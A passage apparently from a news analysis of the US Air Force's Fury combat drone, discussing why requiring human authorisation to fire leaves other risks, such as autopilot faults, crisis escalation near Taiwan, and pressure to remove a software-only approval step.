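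Requiring a human to authorise firing does not remove the other risks. A faulty autopilot could fly a Fury into a crewed jet. During a standoff near Taiwan, a Fury that turned too close to a Chinese fighter could worsen the crisis even without firing a weapon. Shanahan's concern about unproven systems also applies to the sensors and software that inform a pilot's decision to fire.

The speed of combat could eventually erode human control as well. If an enemy's drones could choose targets and fire within seconds, the Air Force might lose aircraft while waiting for a pilot's approval, and commanders would have a reason to ask for the approval step to be removed. If that step exists only in Fury's software, the Air Force could remove it from aircraft already in service, subject to the Pentagon's review rules. Because software is easy to change, building Fury before testing ends is safer, but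 it also means today's limits on the drone's autonomy are not permanent.
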